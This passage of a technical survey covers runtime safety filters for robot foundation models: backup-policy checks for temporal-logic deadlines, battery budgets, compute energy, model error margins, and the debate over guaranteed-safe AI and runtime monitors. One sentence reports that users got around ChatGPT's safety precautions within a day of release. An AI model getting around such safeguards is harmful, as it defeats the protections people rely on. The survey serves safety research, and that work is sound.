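The larger experiment is the laptop search described in the first section, in which the robot also had to visit three regions in any order within 180 steps and avoid two others. Yüksel and Aksaray paired each of the three models with each of two backup policies, funnel and TGPO, and ran each of the six combinations 200 times. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

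| | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe | Formula satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint enforced | 81.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Funnel backup policy | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| TGPO backup policy | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% | 100% |

All 1,200 runs with the method satisfied the formula. The proof predicts this if the dynamics model matches the simulator, so the result mainly confirms that the match was close and the program had no serious bugs. Every successful run in the lower two rows also met the constraint.

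The loss depends heavily on the foundation model. SPOC lost 10 or 22.5 percentage points, while FLaRe lost 1 or 4.5. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute the difference to training. SPOC learned by imitating shortest routes, so it has little experience of the places it reaches after a detour to three regions. PoliFormer learned by trial and error, and FLaRe is a version of SPOC trained further in this way. Trial and error exposes a policy to its own wrong turns and ways to recover from them. This fits the experiments with robot arms, in which demonstrations of detours helped policies recover from a filter's corrections.

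These drawbacks might be greater in other settings. All the runs took place in one house with the laptop in the same place, and a run could last up to 500 steps, so a robot that spent the first 180 steps on the three regions still had 320 left to find the laptop. With a lower step limit, it would probably fail more often.

### How the backup policy changes the cost

The test rejects a move if the backup policy would fail after it, even if another policy would succeed. In the charger example, the backup policy took the direct route of 22 moves, so the robot could make four wrong moves and still meet the deadline. With a roundabout route of 28 moves, it could make only one. The robot would be just as sure to meet the deadline, but the foundation model would have much less freedom.

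Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the difference between the two backup policies arises because fewer moves pass with TGPO, so the program has to change the model's probabilities more. They don't report how many moves passed, but the explanation is plausible given how the two policies learn.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) assigns a time step to every "eventually". For the three regions, the schedule might be steps 40, 95 and 160. During training, the policy earns rewards for meeting these times in order. At run time, a second network estimates which schedule is most likely to work, and the policy follows it. A foundation model searching for a laptop may take the robot far from where it should be under that schedule. The TGPO policy may then fail even though there is still time to visit the regions in a different order.

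The funnel policy comes from a method by Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. The reward at time t is

ρ + γ(t) − ρmax,

where ρ is the current robustness value of the goal, ρmax is its highest possible value, and γ(t) shrinks exponentially as the deadline approaches. For a charger with a threshold of 0.5 metres in a house where no point is more than 8 metres from it, the reward is positive whenever the distance to the charger is below γ(t). With typical settings, that limit falls from 8 metres at the start to about 1.9 metres at step 30 and 0.5 metres at step 60. Because the limit shrinks fastest at the beginning, the policy has a reason to approach early, and a backup policy that hurries leaves more moves open to the foundation model.

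The comparison doesn't isolate the timetable as the cause, because Yüksel and Aksaray also trained the two policies with different learning algorithms.

Neither training method guarantees a policy that always succeeds, and Saxena and colleagues say the advantages they found are empirical. This is less of a problem for Yüksel and Aksaray's proof because the program simulates the backup policy after every candidate move. If the backup policy is poor, the program rejects more moves, but it still cannot approve a move after which that policy fails.

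*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that judging moves by the backup policy can keep a robot from finishing its task. In the paper's simulation, a robot has to travel along a hallway that a faster obstacle repeatedly sweeps through, and its only shelter is a side pocket. A filter that allows one normal step and then simulates the retreat to the pocket sent the robot back whenever the obstacle approached, so the robot never reached its goal. A method called gatekeeper simulates the normal policy for up to ten seconds before the retreat. It found moments when the robot could safely carry on, and the robot reached the goal. This method can't readily be used with a foundation model, because simulating ten seconds of the model's behaviour would require ten seconds of future camera images.

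Using several backup policies looks more practical. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a set of backup policies in parallel. Yüksel and Aksaray's method could do the same, keeping a move if either the funnel policy or the TGPO policy succeeds in simulation after it. At any given step, this would allow at least as many moves as using one policy alone. The proof would still hold, because whichever policy succeeded in the last simulation can supply the next move.

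### Calculating the time to spare

For a simple enough robot, a formula can replace the simulation. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, calculate

time to spare = time left − (worst-case distance) / (top speed − largest disturbance).

Suppose the charger is mounted on a vehicle 3 metres away that can move up to 0.05 metres per step, and 30 steps remain. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 3 + 30 × 0.05 = 4.5 metres. If its top speed is 0.2 metres per step and disturbances can push it back by up to 0.02 metres per step, it needs 25 steps and has five to spare.

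For tasks in a fixed order, the program adds the longest distance the robot might have to travel between one region and the next. If a later task has an earlier deadline, the program also brings the preceding task's deadline forward. At each moment, it treats the smallest time to spare as a control barrier function and makes the smallest change to the robot's velocity that keeps it from falling below zero. The robot can therefore meet its deadlines even while learning by trial and error.

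This version handles continuous motion, moving targets and bounded disturbances, none of which Yüksel and Aksaray's simulation covers. However, it assumes the robot can move at top speed in any direction, and it measures distances in a straight line. A household robot has to turn and go around walls, so the formula would overestimate its time to spare. The simulated backup policy accounts for both.

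### Safe dead ends

None of these tests accounts for the mission. A move can leave SPOC plenty of time to reach the charger but still take it into a corner where it drives against a chair until the run ends.

In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the foundation model could still complete its task safely. They define a safe dead end as a move that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the model with zero probability of completing the task safely. The definition depends on the model, since a different policy might still be able to complete the task safely from the same situation. Yüksel and Aksaray's test cannot detect such dead ends because it is based on a policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the constraint.

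In its simplest form, the ideal rule that Nguyen and colleagues derive, which they call feasible-future decoding, is

new probability of a ∝ p(a) · P(the model finishes safely after a),

where p(a) is the model's own probability for the move. They illustrate it with four moves:

| Move | Model's probability | Chance of finishing safely | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | 0 | 0 |
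| Safe dead end | 8/27 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky but possible | 2/27 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Reliable | 1/27 | 1 | 2/3 |

A filter that removed only the unsafe shortcut would leave the dead end with a probability of 8/11, or 73%. The ideal rule makes the model's least likely move the most likely. Unlike step-by-step masking, this rule is equivalent to sampling runs from the model and keeping only those that end in safe success.

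Estimating the chance of finishing safely requires simulating the foundation model many times for every move, with realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore deploy a rule called VICS-G, which needs much less computation because it doesn't simulate anything. It normally carries out the model's sampled move, but searches for a replacement if that move repeats one that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit prohibition. To find one, it scores the 12 most likely moves by their probability, their immediate risk and a small "continuation" term that penalises recently repeated moves.

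In one run, a robot looking for an apple kept trying to drive forward and failing. Without correction, it accumulated a safety cost of 23 and never found the apple. VICS-G replaced some of these attempts with turns and backward moves, and the robot reached the apple with a safety cost of 11.

### Results on Safety-CHORES

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on Safety-CHORES, a benchmark of simulated household tasks that Zhang and colleagues introduced with SafeVLA. Robots pick up objects, navigate to them or fetch them from elsewhere, and the benchmark penalizes unsafe events such as collisions. "Base" policies are trained only for task success, and "safe" policies have SafeVLA's safety training.

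| Task and policy | Task success, before → after | Mean safety cost, before → after | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, base | 89.4% → 89.4% | 1.66 → 1.63 | 1.9% |
| Pick up, safe | 92.5% → 93.1% | 0.40 → 0.34 | 14.1% |
| Navigate, base | 78.0% → 75.5% | 7.97 → 3.39 | 57.5% |
| Navigate, safe | 85.0% → 85.0% | 1.12 → 0.86 | 23.7% |
| Fetch, base | 48.8% → 51.2% | 15.05 → 10.78 | 28.4% |
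| Fetch, safe | 57.0% → 55.8% | 3.47 → 3.01 | 13.3% |

Safety costs fell in all six settings, with little change in task success. A rule modelled on SafeDec reduced safety costs more, by 36% to 88%, but lowered task success by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Its runs were also shorter, which gave the robot less time to hit anything.

VICS-G gives no guarantee. Even the "safe" fetching robot had an average safety cost of 3 per run. The rule also relied on the simulator for safety costs and the distance to the target, which a real robot would have to estimate.

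The results are weak evidence for the theory of feasible futures. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the continuation term from VICS-G, none of the differences in safety cost was large enough to rule out chance. For the base navigation policy, where VICS-G achieved its largest reduction, the average cost was lower without the term. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from noticing failed moves and trying something else.

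A separate test did simulate the future. Early in a fetching run, the program compared up to three moves by simulating four continuations of each, then returned to VICS-G. The share of runs that completed the task at zero safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, but that is only four more runs out of 172, too few to show that looking ahead helps.

### Choosing among sampled action sequences

Yüksel and Aksaray's method needs a list of possible moves, which a policy with continuous action chunks doesn't provide. A program can create one by sampling several chunks. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion policy, which turns noise into action chunks much as flow matching does, and then uses an automaton to choose among the samples.

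A second network, trained on the same demonstrations, takes the robot's state and a chunk and estimates which facts, such as "drawer open" or "light on", will hold after the next change. That change may come well after the chunk ends, so the network can recognise a movement towards the light switch before the light comes on.

Each automaton state has a value that shrinks with its distance from an accepting state. The instruction F(drawer_open ∧ F light_on) requires the drawer to be open and then the light to be on. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the starting state has a value of 0.81, the state after opening the drawer 0.9, and the accepting state 1. A chunk that has an 80% chance of leading to an open drawer and otherwise makes no progress scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.88. A chunk that leads only to the light makes no progress yet and scores 0.81. The robot carries out the higher-scoring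 chunk, updates the automaton and samples again.

Neither network receives a formula during training. In a simple navigation test, Zoellner and colleagues trained on 10,000 demonstrations, each to a single goal, and the robot then completed sequences of up to five goals in every run. On CALVIN, the simulated robot-arm benchmark, the method satisfied six kinds of composite instruction in 94.3% of runs on average. A real robot arm, trained on 130 demonstrations of handling and pouring from a cereal box, alternated between two bowls for three full cycles in all five attempts.

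Robustness values would be a poor guide here. If "light on" is either true or false, its value is −1 until the light comes on, whether the arm is moving towards the switch or away from it. The learned predictions provide the missing guidance, but they aren't always accurate. The program treats the predicted facts as independent. If a chunk either opens the drawer or turns on the light, with a 50% chance of each but never both, the program still assigns a 25% chance to both.

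Zoellner and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee satisfaction, because it looks only as far as the next change. Suppose a robot has to put a sponge in a drawer and lock the drawer, written as F sponge_inside ∧ F locked. The automaton counts both events as equal progress. If locking looks slightly more likely to succeed, the robot may lock the drawer first and then be unable to put the sponge inside. The method also doesn't address deadlines such as "within 60 steps", because it relies on LTL.

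The two approaches could be combined. A program could sample several chunks, simulate the backup policy after each one, discard any chunk after which the backup policy fails, and use the automaton to choose among the rest. If no chunk passed, the robot would follow the backup policy. If the dynamics model were exact, the proof for single moves would also hold for chunks. None of these experiments tests the combination, and it would be harder to build for an arm than for a wheeled robot, because the program would need a backup policy that can open drawers and a dynamics model that predicts what happens when the gripper touches the handle.

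## Energy limits and other budgets that run out

A backup policy that reaches the charger by step 60 fails if the battery is empty at step 50. An energy limit resembles an invariant in that the charge must never reach zero. However, a robot's charge depends on everything it has done since it last docked, whereas whether it is in the bedroom depends only on its current position. Two robots in the same hallway, facing the same way, may therefore have 20 and 3 watt-hours (Wh) left.

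As with a deadline, checking only whether the battery has run out is too late, because a robot with 3 Wh left may need 5 Wh to get back to the charger. The reserve it must keep depends on its position. The same is true of other budgets that run down and can be renewed, such as the position error a drone is allowed to build up between landmarks when it flies without satellite navigation.

### The battery as a deadline

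The simplest encoding converts the charge into a number of steps, based on the worst-case energy use per step, and applies the deadline methods of the previous section. Suppose a robot starts with 30 Wh, and each one-minute step normally uses 0.4 Wh but can use up to 0.6 Wh. The battery lasts 75 steps at the normal rate but only 50 in the worst case, so the deadline has to be 50. F[0,60] charger would leave a margin of 15 steps at the normal rate, but it is unsafe in the worst case. Yüksel and Aksaray's test would let the robot roam as long as it could still dock by step 60, and the robot could run out of charge in a corridor at step 50.

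A worst case 50% above normal is plausible. Chavan, Joshi and Brocanelli (2025), in *Rethinking Energy Management for Autonomous Ground Robots on a Budget*, drove a wheeled robot along the same indoor route with and without seven extra obstacles. The obstacles raised average energy use by 37%, from 2,232 to 3,051 joules, when the robot drove the route in one direction, but by only 9% when it drove the other way.

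A worst-case deadline leaves energy unused when nothing goes wrong, since the robot still has 10 Wh after 50 normal steps. If a program recomputes the deadline from the battery gauge, the robot can use some of that energy. At step 30, normal use leaves 18 Wh, enough for 30 more steps at the worst rate, so the deadline moves from step 50 to step 60. As long as no step uses more than 0.6 Wh, the deadline never moves earlier, and a backup policy that could meet the old deadline can also meet the new one.

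A deadline counts climbing a ramp and waiting at a door as one step each, so the program can't use it to identify when a longer, flatter route would use less energy.

### Stored energy as part of the state

The second encoding adds the charge e to the robot's state, next to its position, and updates it after every action:

e(next) = e(now) − energy used by the action.

The requirement becomes G[0,T](e > 0), and its robustness value is the lowest charge during the run, in watt-hours. A planner can now compare actions by their energy use, but it must still determine how much charge to reserve when that use is uncertain.

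Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020) introduced a model for this problem in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process consists of states and actions, where an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The consumption version adds a battery capacity, the amount of energy each action uses, and a set of reload states where the battery refills completely. Their algorithm looks for a strategy that never lets the charge fall below zero in any possible run and that also meets a weaker requirement, that the robot visits its targets again and again with probability 1.

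In their example, the robot can store 20 units of energy. From the starting state, it can spend 5 units trying to reach a target, with a 50% chance of success. After a failure, it needs 3 units to return to the start and 2 more to reach a charger. An attempt is therefore safe only with at least 10 units, and with less the robot should recharge. It returns from the charger to the start with 19 units, which is enough for two attempts because it has 11 units left after one failure and 3 after two. With this strategy, it never runs out of energy, and the chance that it fails forever is zero. If an opponent chose the outcomes instead of chance, no strategy could guarantee reaching the target.

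To find such thresholds, the algorithm first computes the charge each state requires for a trip to a reload state:

need(s) = the smallest value, over all actions, of (energy used + the largest need among the possible outcomes),

where reload states count as zero. It repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. If a full battery isn't enough to get from one reload state to another (or back to the same one), the algorithm stops treating that state as a charger and starts again.

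Each action in this model uses a fixed amount of energy, so representing random energy use requires extra states. For an electric car in Manhattan, Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues reduced the range of possible energy use on each street to three values and placed a dummy state for each value between neighbouring intersections. The car enters one of these states at random, and leaving it uses the corresponding amount of energy.

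The probabilities influence how soon the car reaches its targets, but the reserve depends only on the largest of the three values, which is very cautious. If each step has a 10% chance of using 0.6 Wh, ten independent steps will all do so in one run out of ten billion, yet the strategy still reserves 6 Wh for them. The guarantee doesn't apply if a traffic jam makes a step use more than the largest value, because the model doesn't include that case.

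The algorithm is fast because it stores a few thresholds per state instead of a separate state for every charge level. The Manhattan map had 7,378 states, and including the charge level in each state would have increased this to 527,475 at a capacity of 95 units.

It barely accounts for time, however. Recharging is instantaneous in the model, and a strategy that reaches its target with probability 1 may take a very long time to do so. Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, give an example where the algorithm might choose a strategy that takes 20 steps on average when another takes 2 with the same initial charge. They add rules for breaking such ties, which often help but don't guarantee that the chosen strategy is the fastest or meets a deadline.

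### Keeping a verified way back

A consumption Markov decision process requires a complete map. Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, extend the gatekeeper method to budgets that a robot can renew in places it may not have discovered yet. They count what the robot has spent, b, which grows at a rate L that depends on its state and action:

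db/dt = L(x, u) outside the renewal regions, and b returns to a fixed low value inside them.

The amount spent, b, must never exceed the budget B. For a battery, b is the energy used since the last charge and B is the usable capacity.

A conventional planner proposes a nominal trajectory towards the goal. Several times a second, gatekeeper builds candidate trajectories that follow the nominal one for a while and then switch to a backup trajectory leading to a renewal region. A candidate is valid if it stays in the area known to be safe, keeps b within the budget and reaches the renewal region. The robot commits to the valid candidate that switches latest. If no candidate is valid, it keeps following the one it committed to before.

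Their theorem states that a robot with a valid trajectory at the start always respects both the safety constraint and the budget. The proof is similar to the one for deadlines, except that every trajectory the robot commits to must also end somewhere it can safely stay.

The theorem assumes that the robot follows its committed trajectory exactly and that L is known. An upper limit on L would also suffice, since the robot would then spend no more than the program calculates. The theorem also assumes that areas found to be safe remain safe and that renewal regions keep working. For a battery, this last assumption fails if someone unplugs the charger or another robot is using it. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes eware, a version of gatekeeper for batteries, and meSch, an extension that spaces out several robots' visits to a single charger.

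The backup trajectories determine how far the robot can go. Cherenson and colleagues generate them with ReRoot, which grows trees of paths outwards from the renewal regions, so each point in a tree has a route back that uses little of the budget. When the robot discovers a new renewal region, ReRoot starts a new tree there.

Tests of the method used a simulated fixed-wing drone without satellite navigation. The budget was position error, which grew by 3 centimetres per metre flown and returned to zero at landmarks. With a limit of 9 metres, the drone could fly 300 metres between landmarks. It also had to keep at least eight visual features in view, without knowing in advance where they were. The drone turned back several times, mapped more ground on each trip and eventually reached its goal. With a limit of 5 metres, it stayed within the budget but kept flying out and back without reaching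 the goal. A household robot with too small a battery could similarly keep returning to its charger without finishing its task. These were single simulated missions, and neither involved a battery.

### Scheduling the stops

gatekeeper interrupts a plan when the budget gets tight, but it doesn't plan the stops. Thompson, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes*, include the charge in the planning problem itself. Metric temporal logic has time bounds like those of STL, but its formulas are only true or false, with no robustness value.

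In one example, a simulated drone must visit three targets within 25 steps, avoid four areas and cope with wind. Its charge rises by 20 percentage points for each step in a charging region and falls by 10 for each step elsewhere. Even starting with a full battery, the drone must spend at least five of the 25 steps charging. A solver looks for the best trajectory that satisfies the formula and keeps the charge between 0 and 100%. The plan it found visits the second target, recharges, visits the third, recharges again and visits the first.

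When Thompson and colleagues required the drone to reach the third target within 12 steps and extended the mission to 35 steps, the drone no longer had time to visit the second target on the way and had to circle back for it. A program that handled the battery and the deadline separately could easily miss this kind of interaction.

The plan's guarantee depends on a simple battery model in which the drone uses the same amount of energy whether it hovers or accelerates. If the true drain were 12 points per step instead of 10, a full battery would last eight steps instead of ten, and the plan might fail. Because of its upper limit on charge, the model also bars a drone with more than 80% charge from spending a step in a charging region, whereas a real charger would stop at 100%. Solving took 12.4 seconds for the first mission and 21.5 for the second, so the method suits planning before departure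 better than checking each action. Thompson and colleagues also ran a delivery experiment with two real robots, but it did not include a charge variable.

### How much extra energy a disturbance costs

To choose a worst case, an engineer has to know how much additional energy wind or a slippery floor could cost. Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications*, define this as

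extra energy = least energy under the worst disturbance − least energy without a disturbance,

where both runs must satisfy the same formula. For some simple formulas and linear models of motion, they compute each term by quadratic programming, a standard kind of optimisation.

Suppose a robot has to move at least 1 metre in five steps, and its energy use is measured as the sum of the squared control inputs. Without a disturbance, the lowest-energy plan is to move 0.2 metres per step, which uses 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If something can push the robot back by up to 0.02 metres per step, the robot must plan for 1.1 metres, or 0.22 per step. That uses 0.242, so planning for 10% more distance takes 21% more energy.

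Das and colleagues found that the extra energy depends heavily on the type of formula. For a model of a fighter jet, it was 1.787 for staying within a safe range for six steps but only 0.048 for reaching a similar range at step five. Staying in the range takes more energy because the controller has to allow for disturbances at every step, while reaching it depends only on the final state.

These numbers are based on squared inputs and aren't in watt-hours. They leave out the power used by the electronics and the power a motor needs to hold a load still, so an engineer would need a model of the robot's motors before using the numbers to set a battery reserve.

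### A battery check above a foundation model

A VLA model usually has no information about the battery. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes the robot state these models receive as kinematic, such as the positions of the base, arm and gripper. A separate program therefore has to enforce the energy limit. It could combine Yüksel and Aksaray's test with a charge variable:

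1. Read the battery gauge and subtract its possible error.
2. Take a candidate from the foundation model, either a single move or the part of an action chunk that the robot will carry out before the next chunk.
3. Predict where the candidate leads and subtract the most energy it could use, including the computer's share.
4. From there, simulate a backup policy that drives to the charger, and subtract the worst-case use at every step.
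5. Allow the candidate if the charge never falls below a chosen reserve. Otherwise, test another.
6. If no candidate passes, follow the backup policy.

Suppose the robot has 12 Wh left, is 17 steps from the charger and needs no further reserve. Each step uses at most 0.6 Wh. A step away from the charger, followed by the 18-step return, would use at most 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 Wh, so the program allows the step. If that step actually uses 0.4 Wh, 11.6 Wh remain. Another step away and the 19-step return could use 20 × 0.6 = 12 Wh, so the program rejects it.

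The deadline proof also works for energy limits if the assumed gauge error, dynamics model and worst-case energy use are all correct. It can cover a mission with no fixed end, because the check can restart after each recharge. But the backup policy must be able to get the robot home from whatever it is doing. A robot carrying a pan of soup may have to put it down first, which also uses energy.

Looking as far ahead as gatekeeper does isn't practical with a foundation model, so the check would have to run for every chunk, and the robot couldn't tell in advance whether it had enough charge for the whole mission.

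Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that tracks real battery charge while a VLA model controls a robot. The closest result is from a planning study, *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026), in which a language model planned how a robot should build a nine-brick wall when each unit of distance used 25% of the battery. The first plan typically broke the battery limit, for example by moving the robot with no charge left. Each of three other language models, acting as a supervisor, repaired the plan by adding visits to the charger. The units were abstract, and a supervisor is not guaranteed to catch every mistake. *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026) applies a VLA-style model to a household battery rather than a robot's.

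### The energy and delay of running the model

A robot's computer draws on the same battery as its wheels. On Chavan and colleagues' robot, raising the top speed from 0.4 to 2.4 metres per second at a fixed processor speed increased total power by 62%. Raising the processor speed from 1.11 to 2.26 gigahertz at the lowest driving speed increased total power by 56%. The robot used a conventional planner, which needs far less computation than a foundation model.

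Slowing the processor saves power but delays reactions. At 1.11 gigahertz, the time from sensing to a new command rose from 0.36 seconds at the lowest top speed to 1.16 seconds at the highest, because the planner had more options to consider. At the highest top speed, the robot could travel 2.79 metres before it reacted to an obstacle. Chavan and colleagues' controller picks the processor and driving speeds together, with a strict limit on this distance. It can exceed its energy budget, but at a penalty.

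Even small foundation models use a noticeable amount of energy. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measured language and vision-language models with about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5. They drew roughly 6 to 9 watts and used 40 to 212 joules per response, which implies response times of about 7 to 23 seconds. At 9 watts, a computer uses 0.15 Wh a minute, over a third of the 0.4 Wh used by a normal step in the battery example.

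VLA models need faster hardware, such as Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for robots with a rated limit of 130 watts. Running at that limit, it would use 2.2 Wh a minute and empty a 30 Wh battery in 14 minutes, even if the robot never moved. Actual use may be much lower, but a worst-case calculation has to assume the full 130 watts unless an engineer caps the power, which some robot computers allow. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) tests several VLA models on one of these, the older Jetson AGX Orin, which has settings for 15, 30 and 50 watts, with less computing power at the lower ones.

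The fastest processor may not be the most energy-efficient. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) separately measured the power drawn by the computer and by a real robot arm while the π0.5 model controlled the arm. Three of the processors could run the model about five times a second. Of these, Jetson Thor was the most energy-efficient over the whole task, while an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card finished soonest.

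Compressing the model may not help either. Quantization usually makes a network smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits. *LoopQ* (2026) found that it never lowered the energy a VLA policy used in closed-loop operation on the Thor, measured with the fan at full speed and no overheating. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists heat among the main barriers to running these models on robots, because a hot processor slows itself down. The delay can therefore grow during a mission.

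Estimates of the delay vary widely. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0 at 19 runs a second on the Thor, or about 0.05 seconds per run. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates a minimum of 0.34 seconds on the same computer for a different model, which docks a lunar rover. Measured delays can be longer than these calculated minimums. On an RTX 5090 desktop card, the rover model's calculated minimum was 0.108 seconds, but its measured median was 0.225 seconds.

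Suppose a robot waits 0.34 seconds for each chunk and then moves for 0.5 seconds. A trip that needs 60 seconds of motion would take 101 seconds, so the robot would miss a one-minute deadline even if every movement matched the plan. It can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it moves, but then it acts on old images. At half a metre per second, it travels 17 centimetres during the 0.34 seconds of computing.

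A robot also uses energy while it waits. At 24 watts, a one-minute step uses 0.4 Wh, but a 90-second step uses 0.6 Wh. A check that counts energy per step therefore needs a time limit for each step. If the foundation model hasn't produced an action by then, the robot should switch to the backup policy, which can drive it to the charger without running the large model.

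## Testing and monitoring when the model of the robot may be wrong

A robot can get stranded in a hallway even when a check on its battery or deadline comes with a valid proof. The proof shows only that the run satisfies the formula if certain assumptions hold, and these can fail on a physical robot in several ways.

Suppose the formula is F[0,60] charger ∧ G[0,T] ¬bedroom, and a simulation has shown that the backup policy will satisfy it. If the robot's detector mistakes a white laundry basket for the charger, the robot will dock at the basket on time and record the formula as satisfied. The map may be out of date because someone has closed a door that the backup policy was going to use. The wheels may slip on a rug, so that the robot moves only 0.18 metres when commanded to move 0.2. A person may step into the hallway, which the simulation treated as free space because the floor plan doesn't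 include people.

People also make some requirements impossible to guarantee. A robot can't ensure that it always stays at least half a metre from people, because someone can walk up to it while it is standing still. An engineer can only constrain the robot's own behaviour, for instance by requiring it to stop before anyone gets that close. Guaranteeing even that depends on an assumption about how fast people move.

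### How errors use up the margin

The robustness value measures how much error a plan can tolerate. Both conditions in the formula compare a distance with a threshold. If the robot's true position is never more than e metres from the predicted one, each predicted distance is wrong by at most e. STL's operators only change signs and pick the smallest or largest value, so the robustness value of the whole formula is also wrong by at most e. For example, if the predicted value is 0.20 metres and the position error is at most 0.05 metres, the true value is at least 0.15 metres.

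However, errors can accumulate. If each move can miss by 1 centimetre, the prediction can be 30 centimetres off after 30 steps, and a plan with a predicted margin of 0.20 metres may fail by 0.10 metres. Tightening the constraint in advance by the largest possible error prevents this. The check then accepts a move only if the predicted robustness value is above 0.30, so the robot has to plan to stay 30 centimetres away from the bedroom and to stop within 0.2 metres of the charger instead of 0.5.

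The tightened requirement rules out every route that passes close to the bedroom door, although most of them would have been fine. If the prediction covers 50 steps, the possible error reaches 0.5 metres and the tightened requirement becomes impossible, because the robot would have to be less than zero metres from the charger. Measuring the robot's position frequently reduces how much the requirement must be tightened. If the robot measures its position every ten steps and steers back to the predicted path, the error stays near 10 centimetres, plus the measurement error.

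Slipping also slows the robot down. A robot 4.4 metres from the charger needs 22 moves of 0.2 metres, but 25 if slipping shortens each move to 0.18 metres. With 30 steps left, a check that allows for this much slip leaves the robot five steps for its search instead of eight.

Such a margin would not help with the laundry basket, because the basket may be in a different room from the charger, and tightening the constraint by several metres would rule out every plan.

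### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can ever establish much about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems in safety-critical roles should come with a quantitative guarantee with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound. Yüksel and Aksaray's deadline check has all three. Its world model is the floor plan and the dynamics model, its specification is an STL formula, and it verifies each move by simulating the backup policy.

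Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while a drone or a car operates in a world that nobody can describe completely. Dickson thinks we can at best get a guarantee about a rough approximation of the system's behaviour over a short period. Exact predictions would also require far more data about the starting conditions than anyone can collect.

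Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, responded in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A robot's model could similarly assume that people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, without predicting where they will go. But if the robot takes half a second to stop, it has to allow for each person coming a metre closer in that time, and in a narrow hallway it might not be able to move at all while someone is there.

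Ammann also suggests a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes and switches to a backup controller if they diverge. One of Ammann's examples is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that imitated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on its error. A monitor could detect when the approximation stopped working.

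Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied that monitoring is well worth doing, but that anyone who believed the guarantee would see no need for it. The second claim seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can show that the model no longer applies. But it is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", since the robot may already have broken its constraint by the time the monitor reacts.

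Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to account for such doubts. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, this is 94% for 60 steps but only 61% for 500. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from observations of the real robot.

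The two sides disagree less about robots than the argument suggests. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable when the outcome depends on what individual people do, as it often does in a home. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, points out that engineers already simplify a complicated world into models and design systems to fit them. This is much easier in a fenced-off warehouse than in a family kitchen.

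The proposal's main funder in Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed its priorities. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that its programme would expand beyond controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), puts cybersecurity first and physical systems later. ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress and faster feedback in software, not to Dickson's arguments. Still, the new order is consistent with Dickson's view that proofs about code are much more achievable than proofs about the physical world.

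The plan cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proof concerned only the kernel's code and did not establish that the helicopter would fly safely. The plan also leaves open how the recipient of a proof can know that it applies to the system in question. A robot with worn wheels or updated software may no longer match the robot described in the proof.

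### Layered guardrails

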